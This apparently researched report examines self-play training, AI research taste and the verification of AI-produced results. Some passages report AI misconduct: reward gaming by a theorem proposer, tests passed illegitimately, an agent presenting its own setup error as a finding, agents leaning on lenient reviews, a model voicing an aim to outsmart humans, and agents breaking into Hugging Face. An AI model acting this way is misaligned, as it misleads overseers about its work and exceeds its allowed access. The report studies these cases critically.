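In most self-play experiments, the gains come early and then level off. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) reports a run that improved on a question-answering benchmark for a few rounds and then stayed flat until round 40. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) notes that several methods stall or get worse over many rounds. *Dr. Zero* (2026) extended the design to agents that answer questions by searching for information, and matched or beat systems trained on curated questions. But Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, list it among the systems whose performance peaked early and then declined. When they ran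 the Absolute Zero setup, the solver got worse and the proposer began generating a narrow range of problems, even though Python was still checking every answer.

Researchers have proposed several explanations. Liu and colleagues argue that a closed loop can only rework what the model already contains, so it eventually needs outside material. Their experiments were small and used a new measure of how much a model can learn from a set of tasks, which few others have tested. *R-Diverse* (2026) points to a "diversity illusion", in which the questions look different but exercise the same skills. A study summarized in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that collapse is the normal outcome when a system fails to filter its training data or to tie its rewards to something real.

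The clearest demonstration is *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which ran self-play for much longer than earlier studies. A Solver tries to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For each theorem the Solver has not yet proved, a Conjecturer writes a simpler, related one for practice. If the Conjecturer is rewarded only for difficulty, it eventually exploits the formula by writing theorems that are hard enough to earn a reward but teach the Solver little. More than 80% of its theorems ended in long strings of alternatives ("A or B or C"), compared with less than 10% of the originals. Bailey and colleagues therefore added a Guide, which scores each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. The Conjecturer's reward is the difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score.

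After 200 rounds of self-play, a model with seven billion weights had proved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion weights proved in four attempts at each. The comparison favored the small model, which had trained on these same theorems and made about 1,600 attempts at each, with a theorem counted as proved if any attempt succeeded. A fairer comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same small model. Self-play eventually proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved.

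Even so, Bailey and colleagues estimate that their method would level off after proving about 67% of the theorems. The type of curve they fitted always has a ceiling, so the fit doesn't prove that one exists, but the estimate changed little when they left out the last part of the run. The Guide accounts for little of the improvement. Without it, the estimated ceiling was 65.5%, and the researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Giving the Conjecturer unsolved theorems as targets seems to have mattered more. When it was given neither a target theorem nor a Guide, it produced plenty of hard, solvable problems, but the Solver did no better than with ordinary training.

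*CompassPlay* also relies on targets, in this case 32 mathematics problems with known solutions. Equally hard tasks can teach different things, so the proposer's reward is larger the closer a new task comes to pushing the model's weights in the same direction as training on the target problems would. This reward beat Absolute Zero's by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics. But the proposer can exploit it too, by copying. In a version for theorem proving that compared each new theorem with one the proposer had just seen, 96% of the eligible theorems were near copies by round 75. A bonus for novelty suppressed the copying.

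Other successors bring in outside material. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes two: R-Few, which draws on labeled examples, and SPICE, which writes questions from documents. The best evidence that some kinds of self-play may not plateau comes from *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, by Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026). Their system searches for computer programs whose output is useful training data. Neither the part that generates the data nor the part that learns from it trains on any natural data, yet the learner's prediction error on natural data falls predictably as the system uses more computing power. The researchers call this a proof of concept, and predicting data better is still a long way from solving useful problems.

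The 2026 methods last longer and reach higher scores than the 2025 ones, but nobody has yet shown a loop of this kind that improves indefinitely at solving problems.

### What people still decided

In each of the main systems, people chose which tasks the system could work on, how it would check the results and how to measure progress.

| System | Domain | Verifier | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
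| Absolute Zero | Short Python programs | Running the program | Coding and mathematics benchmarks |
| R-Zero | Mathematics questions | A vote among the Solver's answers | Mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Software tests | Two coding benchmarks |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | Theorems in Lean | The Lean proof checker | Share of 3,323 chosen theorems proved |

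The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) finds that recent methods generally reduce their reliance on one source of human design at a time. R-Zero did not use a program to check answers, but it was limited to mathematics, where answers are easy to compare. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver. A judge that is a language model may make the same mistakes as the solver, much as R-Zero's majority vote did.

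People also made less visible contributions. Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's instructions after a long test run in which they looked for flaws in the invented theorems and told the Guide to mark down theorems that had them. In effect, they supplied some of the judgment about what makes a good problem. Zhao and colleagues noticed that a Llama model in their experiments sometimes produced worrying reasoning, including an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They concluded that self-play still needs human oversight, even if it no longer needs human-written problems.

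None of these rewards depends on whether anybody needs the answer. Absolute Zero would reward a proposer for the digit-sum program if the solver found it hard enough, even though the answer is useless. The tasks are exercises, valuable for what the model learns from them. But the mismatch between cartons and single items in the billing office was worth finding because customers kept disputing their bills. A solve rate doesn't measure that kind of value, and recognizing it takes something closer to research taste.

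If self-play were extended beyond code and mathematics, the proposer would also have to invent much more. In Lean, it only has to state a theorem, because the proof checker already exists. Bailey and colleagues point out that to train a robot, the proposer would have to invent a goal, a simulated world to pursue it in, and a way to score the result.

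## Whether AI systems can choose problems worth solving

A system that looks for useful work will often find more problems than it can take on. In the billing office, the system might have looked into late payments or misspelled addresses instead of the disputes over cartons. Testing the conversion routine on last year's invoices can show whether it works, but not whether fixing the addresses would have been a better use of the time.

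Finding out whether a problem was worth choosing also takes a long time. In Bailey and colleagues' experiments, a model could attempt a theorem about 1,600 times and find out each time whether the proof was valid, but a researcher who chooses a project may wait a year for one ambiguous result. The project can fail because of a bad idea, poor execution or bad luck, and nobody learns what the rejected projects would have produced. Feedback this slow and incomplete makes it hard for a model to learn how to choose projects.

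Researchers who test how well AI systems choose problems therefore need a substitute for the missing verifier. They have compared models' choices with experts' opinions, the research people later published, and the work of an admired scholar, all of which are imperfect measures of a choice's value.

*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* points out that research taste guides open-ended decisions throughout a project. A researcher has to decide which question to ask, which method to try and when to give up. A model may be good at one of these decisions and poor at another.

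### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two research proposals experts would prefer. The proposals were for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems and often has no clear measure of success. Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a fellowship program at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals. One question was why defenses against malicious instructions do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks in real use. The model then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions.

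Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set, first alone and then in pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores.

Two researchers' initial preferences matched 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussions, counting only judgments in which the researcher felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would make the same choice on these pairs 77% of the time.

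Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time. The rest did no better than guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. Because there were so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The ranking of the models is therefore unreliable, and even Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance. The models' rapid progress at solving problems does not seem to have carried over to this kind of judgment.

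Fable 5 did much worse when both proposals answered the same question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about four of the other 18, far fewer than guessing would give. On those 18 pairs, the models put too much weight on how well each proposal answered the question, against the scoring guide's instructions. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points.

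This mistake matters for auto-automation because developers train models to answer what a user asks, and that training may get in the way when the better proposal departs from the question. The models also made cruder errors. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's estimate of which was better by up to 25 points. When Baig and colleagues supplied examples of earlier judgments, models often looked for shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

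The experts' disagreements help explain why a better answer key would be hard to write. In transcripts of their discussions, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. Another 21% arose because researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success, and 17% arose because one of them had misread the proposal. Experiments could settle some of the factual disputes but not how much novelty should count.

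In the forum discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that neither side had a fair chance, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used little text for its reasoning and could not search the web. Each researcher did have just 150 minutes, including discussion, for 15 proposals. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest, and with more time and better tools it might well come closer to the researchers. But even a perfect score would only show that a model could predict the views of ten people, who might be wrong about which projects will succeed.

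### Proposing questions and methods

*TASTE* gives a model two finished options, but a system that finds its own tasks also has to come up with the options. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests this ability. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature of four research fields as it stood in 2025. *IdeaTaste* scores the proposals by how closely they match papers published in the same fields in 2026.

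As a group, the models' proposals drew on as wide a range of earlier work as the human papers did and covered the same tasks and methods, but they rarely contained the same concrete approaches. By this measure, models are better at identifying what interests researchers in a field than at devising specific ways to pursue it.

Matching human papers is an odd goal in one respect, because the most valuable proposal might be one that nobody else had thought of. *IdeaTaste* also reports a review in which experts rated AI proposals and the 2026 papers without knowing which was which. The AI proposals scored closest to the papers on presentation and furthest below them on expected success. Proposals whose ideas matched no human paper scored lowest. If models were regularly finding opportunities that people had missed, these proposals should have scored higher. Still, a low average could hide a few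 excellent ideas, and reviewers may distrust unfamiliar ones.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found almost the opposite pattern in political science. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model wrote 15 proposals after seeing summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist who had been Hall's adviser. Doctoral students in the field and AI graders then compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about something important if nobody yet knew the answer.

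GPT-4's designs beat those of Snyder's papers only 9% of the time, but almost all the leading models released since January 2026 won more often than they lost. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which is a weak comparison because the two groups differ in many other ways. The 2026 models looked for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule changes one thing for some people and not for others. A very close election is one example, since the winner and the loser had nearly the same support.

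Graders found the models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's, even when the designs were better. But the human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were good. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a political question is a meaningful target, or whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. The graders did not know who had written each question, so the second explanation works only if they could guess. And if their verdicts had been pure noise, the models would have won about half of the comparisons.

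The comparison was also uneven. Snyder's papers were the successes of a long career, while the models' proposals had not been selected this way, which probably made it harder for the models to win on questions. The age of some papers may have helped the models on design, because researchers have developed better methods since then.

*IdeaTaste* finds that models are better at directions than approaches, while Hall and Myers find that they are better at designs than questions. These findings can be reconciled because the two studies test different things. In *IdeaTaste*, a model does well on directions if it takes up what researchers in the field are already working on, which it can infer from recent papers. Hall and Myers set a much higher standard for questions, which must be at least as good as a leading scholar's. The approaches are also different. A reader can judge on paper whether a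 close election makes a convincing natural experiment, and the technique is well known, whereas finding out whether a new machine learning method works usually requires an experiment that nobody has run. Models seem able to follow a field's interests and apply its established methods, but they are weaker at asking better questions than its best researchers do and at predicting which new approach will succeed.

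AI systems could quickly get better at choosing problems where feedback is fast. Hall and Myers cite an October 2026 analysis by a group called P-Zero, which estimated that AI's "experimental research taste" in AI research had doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeded an expert baseline. They point out that results are much easier to judge in AI research than in politics, because an experiment often produces a clear score. Judgment about experiments is also only one part of choosing what to work on.

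### Choosing what to do next

After a project starts, researchers still have to decide which early results to trust and whether to change direction. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents make these decisions by giving them the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the models, and computing power for experiments. The original authors reviewed what the agents wrote. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they gave the agents' two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections.

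The agents proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, then dropped them after quick tests on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both runs ended with less than half of the $3,000 spent and hours left before the deadline.

The agents also had warnings that the work was going badly. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to use AI review tools, which found many of the problems that human reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. According to R&D World, they gave too much weight to the most lenient tool and cited it in their final reports. More feedback would probably not have saved these projects, because the agents didn't conclude from the feedback they already had that a direction was hopeless.

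Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. They may also have preferred the approach they had spent months on. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since surpassed.

The research group Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own work and found some of the same weaknesses. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then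 presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

A system that picked its own next task would waste effort because of that mistake. An apparently surprising result is often a good reason to start a new project, and this one would have led to a project about a setting that GPT-6 Astra had chosen badly.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In the research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on average, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to how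 well a model does this kind of work.

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A person who reads both versions can correct for this, but in a task loop without people, the same model might propose a direction, carry it out and then decide that it had gone well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports that Epoch's narrower test of whether models can invent a new training method also had a negative result.

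A system that looks for new tasks also has to judge whether they are new, which is difficult. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 after teams of specialists had used it on scientific problems. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analyzing data, but it tended to overestimate the novelty of minor variations on earlier work and was a poor judge of which technical details mattered most.

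People who build these models report a similar division of labor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Yet the company's staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a Russian news report on the study, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Researchers who work on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the key ideas. Those who work on the first stage had developed some ideas jointly with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still the better judge of which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last. Staff may overrate their own contribution, and it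 is hard to separate an idea from the work that showed it was good.

### Choosing a business or an office problem

A business has something close to a verifier, because customers either pay or don't. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. He did not suggest a product or market.

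The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service called Prebid Brief. Cities and counties discuss parks and water projects in public meetings long before they invite bids. Prebid Brief would tell equipment sales representatives which projects were getting funding or design work, so they could approach the buyer early. To produce the first issues, Fable 5.2 read public agendas from 201 local governments. It also compiled files on the equipment cities already owned, including its age and purchase price, and drew up a marketing plan and prices for the service.

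This is much closer to auto-automation than an agent that writes posts for an existing blog. Mollick supplied the objective and the limits, and the model found a specific group of customers with a plausible need. The need also suits the model's strengths, since few people would want to read 201 sets of agendas. But Mollick tried the model shortly before its public release, so the year of sales that would really test the idea had barely begun. Sales representatives may already hear about these projects from the engineers who design them. Even if the business makes money, nobody will know whether one of the other 21 ideas would have made more.

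Inside a company, the equivalent is an agent that looks for needs nobody has mentioned, such as the mismatch between cartons and single items. It has to avoid false alarms as well as find real problems. Suppose it reads 10,000 messages a month, of which 20 reveal a problem worth fixing. It flags 16 of the 20, but also 2% of the other messages, or about 200. A manager who spends ten minutes on each of the 216 suggestions will need 36 hours to find the 16 good ones.

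If the agent caught every real problem, the manager would hear about only four more. If it instead cut its false alarms to 0.2% of the ordinary messages, the manager would have 36 suggestions to check, which would take six hours. Because problems worth solving are rare among the things an agent might notice, most of the value comes from leaving out the rest. An agent that acted on its own suggestions would save the manager's time, but it would make 200 unnecessary changes a month.

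Agents that choose their own aims can choose ones that nobody wanted, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Whether cheap attempts make choosing less important

Scientists have time for only a limited number of projects in a career, so a talent for picking good ones is valuable. If an AI system could try a thousand ideas in a week, it could keep the few that worked without predicting which ones they would be. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its own code in roughly this way, by trying changes and testing the results. On this view, research taste is mostly a way to save effort, and it will become less valuable as ideas become easier to try.

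How far this is true depends on the cost of checking:

cost per useful result = (cost of an attempt + cost of a check) ÷ share of attempts that are useful

Suppose an attempt costs $10, an expert charges $100 to judge the result, and one attempt in a hundred is useful. Each useful result then costs $11,000. Making attempts free lowers this only to $10,000, while choosing problems well enough to double the share of useful attempts lowers it to $5,500. If a computer can check each result for $1 instead, a useful result costs $1,100, and making attempts free lowers this to $100. Cheap attempts can therefore replace good choices of problem when checking is also cheap, but choosing well remains more valuable when an expert has to judge every result.

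Trying many times also requires a setting that the system can reset. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* makes this point about training, where having answers a computer can check is not enough. A thousand agents can work on identical copies of the same software project, but they can't all practice buying things on Amazon, which would detect and block them. Choosing a business has a similar limit. A system could perhaps launch all 22 of Fable 5.2's ideas, but it could not launch Prebid Brief a hundred times to the same sales representatives, who would remember a bad first email.

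There is also little evidence that producing more ideas or making more attempts compensates for weak judgment. The 90,000 proposals in *IdeaTaste* were easy to produce, but the unusual ones seemed the least promising. Nobody carried them out to check. The problems that Bailey and colleagues' Conjecturer wrote without a target theorem added nothing to ordinary training. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could have made more attempts but stopped. GPT-6 Astra misread the results of its pilot experiment, so a model that chooses poorly before seeing results may also choose poorly after seeing them.

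Attempts at the frontier are not especially cheap yet either. OpenAI calculates that, at the prices it charges customers, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. At that cost, the choice of experiments still matters a lot.

Cheaper computing might do more good if a system used it to choose problems. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, which suggests that extra effort can improve judgment, but none of the other models that Baig and colleagues tested at different levels of effort improved in both versions of the test. A system could also run several small pilot studies before committing to a large project, as careful researchers do, if it could interpret the results correctly.

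The argument for trying many problems is strongest in mathematics, where a system can work through a long list of open problems and a proof checker can easily reject the failures. But mathematicians wrote those lists, and they chose problems whose answers they thought would matter. A proof checker doesn't test for that, so it would also accept any number of true theorems that no mathematician has a use for.

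## How AI systems solve new problems and who checks the answers

When people supply the problem, the best AI systems can often solve it, even if experts have failed to for decades. Someone then has to check the answer, which can take much longer than producing it. A computer can check an enormous formal proof within about a day, but to find out whether a new drug prevents heart attacks, doctors have to give it to thousands of patients and wait.

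### How long a task AI can complete

In March 2025, METR, an organization that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon, now a common measure of problem-solving ability. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. This length measures the task's difficulty, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than a person would.

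METR sets the human times by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and averaging the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and the 50% horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%.

In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 61 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR thought the models companies were using internally had probably reached 16 hours or more, but it warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. When METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for just five of those, estimating the rest. Developers have released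 stronger models since May, so the horizon is probably longer now, but METR can't tell how much longer from these tasks.

The horizon is much shorter at higher levels of reliability. For the same public models, the 80% horizon was about an hour and a half. Both figures fit a simple formula, where *t* is the human time in hours and the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

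odds of success = (12 ÷ *t*)^(2/3)

At 12 hours, the odds of success are 1, a 50% chance. At 1.5 hours, they are 8^(2/3) = 4, an 80% chance. If the formula also held for shorter tasks, a model would reach 95% at about nine minutes and 99% at less than a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result. The 95% and 99% figures are therefore only rough guides.

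A 50% horizon also doesn't show how widely success rates vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained, the goal is clear and a program can score the result. The people METR timed for comparison knew little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours, and perhaps much less for somebody who already knows the code. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

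AI systems can also pass automatic tests without properly solving the task. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes to be illegitimate. METR therefore has people review suspicious runs before it publishes a result.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test because no expert has solved them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) lists results including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. It also lists a way to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* matrices in about *n*^2.25 operations, down from the previous record of about *n*^2.37.

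OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to the company's account in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The prompt told the model to give a full solution even if the problem was unsolved. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes a few exceptions to this procedure, including the work on the Riemann zeta function, which people also edited to make it easier to read.

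The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model succeeded, at least partly, on about 9% of the problems. If failures used as much computing power as successes, each success required the equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro, which is very little for a problem that had occupied specialists for years. But in METR's terms, this work doesn't add up to one very long task, because a thousand one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

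The model did only part of the task loop:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Finding | Mostly mathematicians, although the model may have posed some problems |
| Choosing | OpenAI, which gave the model about 4,000 problems |
| Solving | The model |
| Checking | The model as it worked, Lean for about 45% of the papers, and people |
| Putting to use | OpenAI published the papers, and mathematicians have to understand and build on them |

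It is uncertain whether people found all the problems or the model found some itself. Several mathematicians suggested to Scientific American that the model had posed some of the questions, because these were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If the mathematicians are right, this work would be much closer to auto-automation. The prompts would probably settle the matter, but OpenAI has not released them.

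The 45% figure for checking comes from the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics. Other counts differ because OpenAI kept adding Lean code after the release, and because some people count papers while others count problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported Lean code for 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%, on the day of the release.

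A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One had a wrong sign that invalidated its central argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, and the checker would have rejected one containing that error. OpenAI also revised 14 other papers. The company says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

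Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small number, but it counts only the fatal errors found within one day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the papers to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the papers without Lean proofs.

Checking those papers by hand will take a long time, and a faster model would only add to the backlog. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He thought seven were notable, and only one of those had a Lean proof. Many of the papers run to more than 100 pages, and some are badly written. One mathematician couldn't understand the paper on one of his favorite problems. The model spent the equivalent of about three hours on an average result. If a specialist needed two weeks to check each of the roughly 400 papers without a Lean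 proof, checking them all would take about 16 years of work.

### What a proof checker can confirm

A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to read them all. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than any person could check. The next day, the nonprofit that develops Lean said it had run the checker and had full confidence in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The checker is a small program called the kernel. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

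Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations. After years of review, the referees at a leading journal could not certify the whole proof, so Hales set out to have a computer check it, according to The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

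AI systems are now doing much of the translation into Lean as well. The startup Axiom Math used a group of agents to convert the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,654 pages, into roughly 16 million lines of checked code. The company gave the agents only a loose structure, and an employee says in Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the agents found their own tasks. They did so only in a limited sense, because people had chosen the book and the agents just had to work out which part to do next.

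A proof checker can confirm that code proves a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means what people think it means. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a proof written for the proof checker Lean. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues showed that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

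A more serious dispute concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense, which is part of another Millennium Prize problem. But *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on Peter Woit's blog, argues that the code proves only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem specifically excludes. Lean can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about which theorem must be proved to win the prize.

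Mathematicians also want more from a proof than correctness. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, warned that AI companies might close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. If new problems come partly from people's efforts to understand old solutions, a large number of unreadable proofs could slow the search for new problems. But AI may also help explain the proofs. Within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, other groups were using AI agents to write explanations of that proof.

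### Finding and fixing flaws in software

In software security, AI systems find flaws much faster than people fix them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed it in November 2026 and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4% of these flaws were marked as fixed (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

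Some of the reports were probably recent, so the gap may shrink. But for each one, a maintainer has to confirm that the flaw is real, change the code without breaking other programs that depend on it, and release a new version. Users then have to install it. Finding twice as many flaws would do little for security if the maintainers were already fully occupied.

AI can also do more of the checking. A test suite runs a program on some inputs and compares the results with the right answers, so it misses flaws that those inputs don't trigger. Formal verification instead proves that the program has some property for every input the proof covers. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a set of slides by the creator of the Lean language, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression program, in Lean and then proved the new version correct. The AI had no special training in proving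 theorems, and de Moura says experts had not expected this to be possible yet.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Claude sometimes found and patched a bug before it could complete a proof, so it also checked its own fix.

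People once needed 20 person-years to prove that all of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Many properties are much narrower. For example, Claude proved that certain test programs built from one library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The library could pass that check and still calculate the wrong answer. Even so, Claude produced proofs for so many libraries that this kind of checking must now take far less work than it used to.

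### When checking becomes the scarce input

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini and colleagues (2026) argue that verification will become the main limit on what an economy can do with AI. In their model, the cost of having a machine do a task falls quickly, while the cost of checking the result falls slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. This widens the gap between what AI systems can produce and what people can afford to check. Income would shift towards those who can confirm that work is sound or accept liability if it isn't.

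They also expect fewer experts to be available to check the answers. Experts develop their judgment by doing junior work, which companies will increasingly give to machines. And when experts correct an AI system's mistakes, their corrections can be used to train AI to replace them.

A company may also have good reason to skip the check. Suppose an AI agent produces a report with a 2% chance of a serious error. The error would cost the company $1,000 and its customers $9,000, and an expert would charge $100 to look for it. Without the check, the company's expected loss is $20, so it saves $80 on average by skipping it. But the expected loss to the company and its customers together is $200, twice the price of the check. Catalini and colleagues worry that many such decisions, each sensible for the company that makes it, could fill the economy with hidden errors.

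Their argument is weakest where a computer can check the answers. Verifying software security used to depend on a few specialists, and Claude has now done a good deal of that work. Cheap verifiers also make training easier, and Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* gives this as one reason AI improved so quickly at mathematics. In these fields, the costs of solving problems and checking answers can fall together. People still have to decide which statements are worth proving and whether the formal version matches what they meant.

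Drug trials fit the argument much better. Suppose 2% of patients have a heart attack each year and a new drug would reduce this to 1.5%. By the usual statistical standard, a one-year trial needs about 22,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A three-year trial needs about 7,000. Even if an AI system designed the drug in an afternoon, the trial would need just as many patients and just as much time, because researchers have to wait for heart attacks to happen. AI could still help by choosing better candidate drugs, so that fewer trials fail, or perhaps by finding an earlier sign that a drug is working. But that sign would need its own trials before doctors could rely on it.

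Policy is harder still to verify. A city that raises its bus fares can't see how many people would have ridden at the old fare, and fuel prices or the weather may also change ridership. Residents may disagree about whether success means fewer cars, a balanced budget or cheaper travel for the poor. A trial in several districts could measure some of the effects, but it couldn't settle what the city should be trying to achieve.

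The full task loop should therefore become automatic much sooner for some problems than for others, even when AI systems solve them equally well. A system that improves software could make thousands of attempts before a single drug trial finished enrolling patients.

### How errors add up over a long chain

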